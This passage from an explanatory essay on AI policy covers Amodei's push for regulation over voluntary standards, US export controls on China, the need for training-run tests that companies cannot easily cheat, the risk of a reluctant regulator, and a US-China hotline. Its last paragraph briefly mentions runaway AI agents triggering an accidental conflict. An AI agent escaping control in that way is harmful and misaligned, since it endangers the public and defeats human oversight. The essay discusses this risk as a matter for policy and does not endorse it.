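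China was excluded in a different way. Amodei wanted eventual coordination with its government, but he also wanted to keep advanced chips from it. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that in November he supported three bills to tighten American export controls. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the proposal to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The United States could offer to ease export controls in return for an agreement, but the controls give China little reason to slow down if it expects them to stay in place either way.

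### Who could make a limit stick

In September, Amodei already thought regulation was the most effective way to slow the industry, because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. He expected legislation to take time, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. By the end of November he was more insistent that voluntary action was not enough, since a single company that ignored the standards could endanger the public.

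Under a law, companies would no longer have to persuade reluctant rivals to join, or punish one another for cheating. The antitrust problem would also largely disappear, because companies that each obey a statute are not conspiring with one another. These advantages make the case for law the strongest explanation for why the companies did not get further by themselves. The prospects for legislation in the United States had also improved, which The Business Times attributed to Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern.

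The case for better measurement is still strong, because the law Amodei wants depends on it. An agency that can block a training run needs a test that companies can't easily cheat on and a threshold it can defend in court. If it blocked a run on weak evidence, the company would sue, and without a usable test it might never block anything. Engineers can work on such tests now, before any legislature decides how to use them.

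The regulator could also fail because of the people who run it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. His complaint has some force when the president has called the danger a hoax, because that president would appoint many of the people who apply the law. Courts can correct an agency that exceeds its powers, but they are much less able to make a reluctant agency use them.

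An American law would not bind a company in China, so China's government would also have to be willing to restrain its own developers. The hotline is a modest start because it could stop either country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, an accident similar to the one in Critch's Flash War. But a government can report incidents honestly and still develop AI as fast as it likes.
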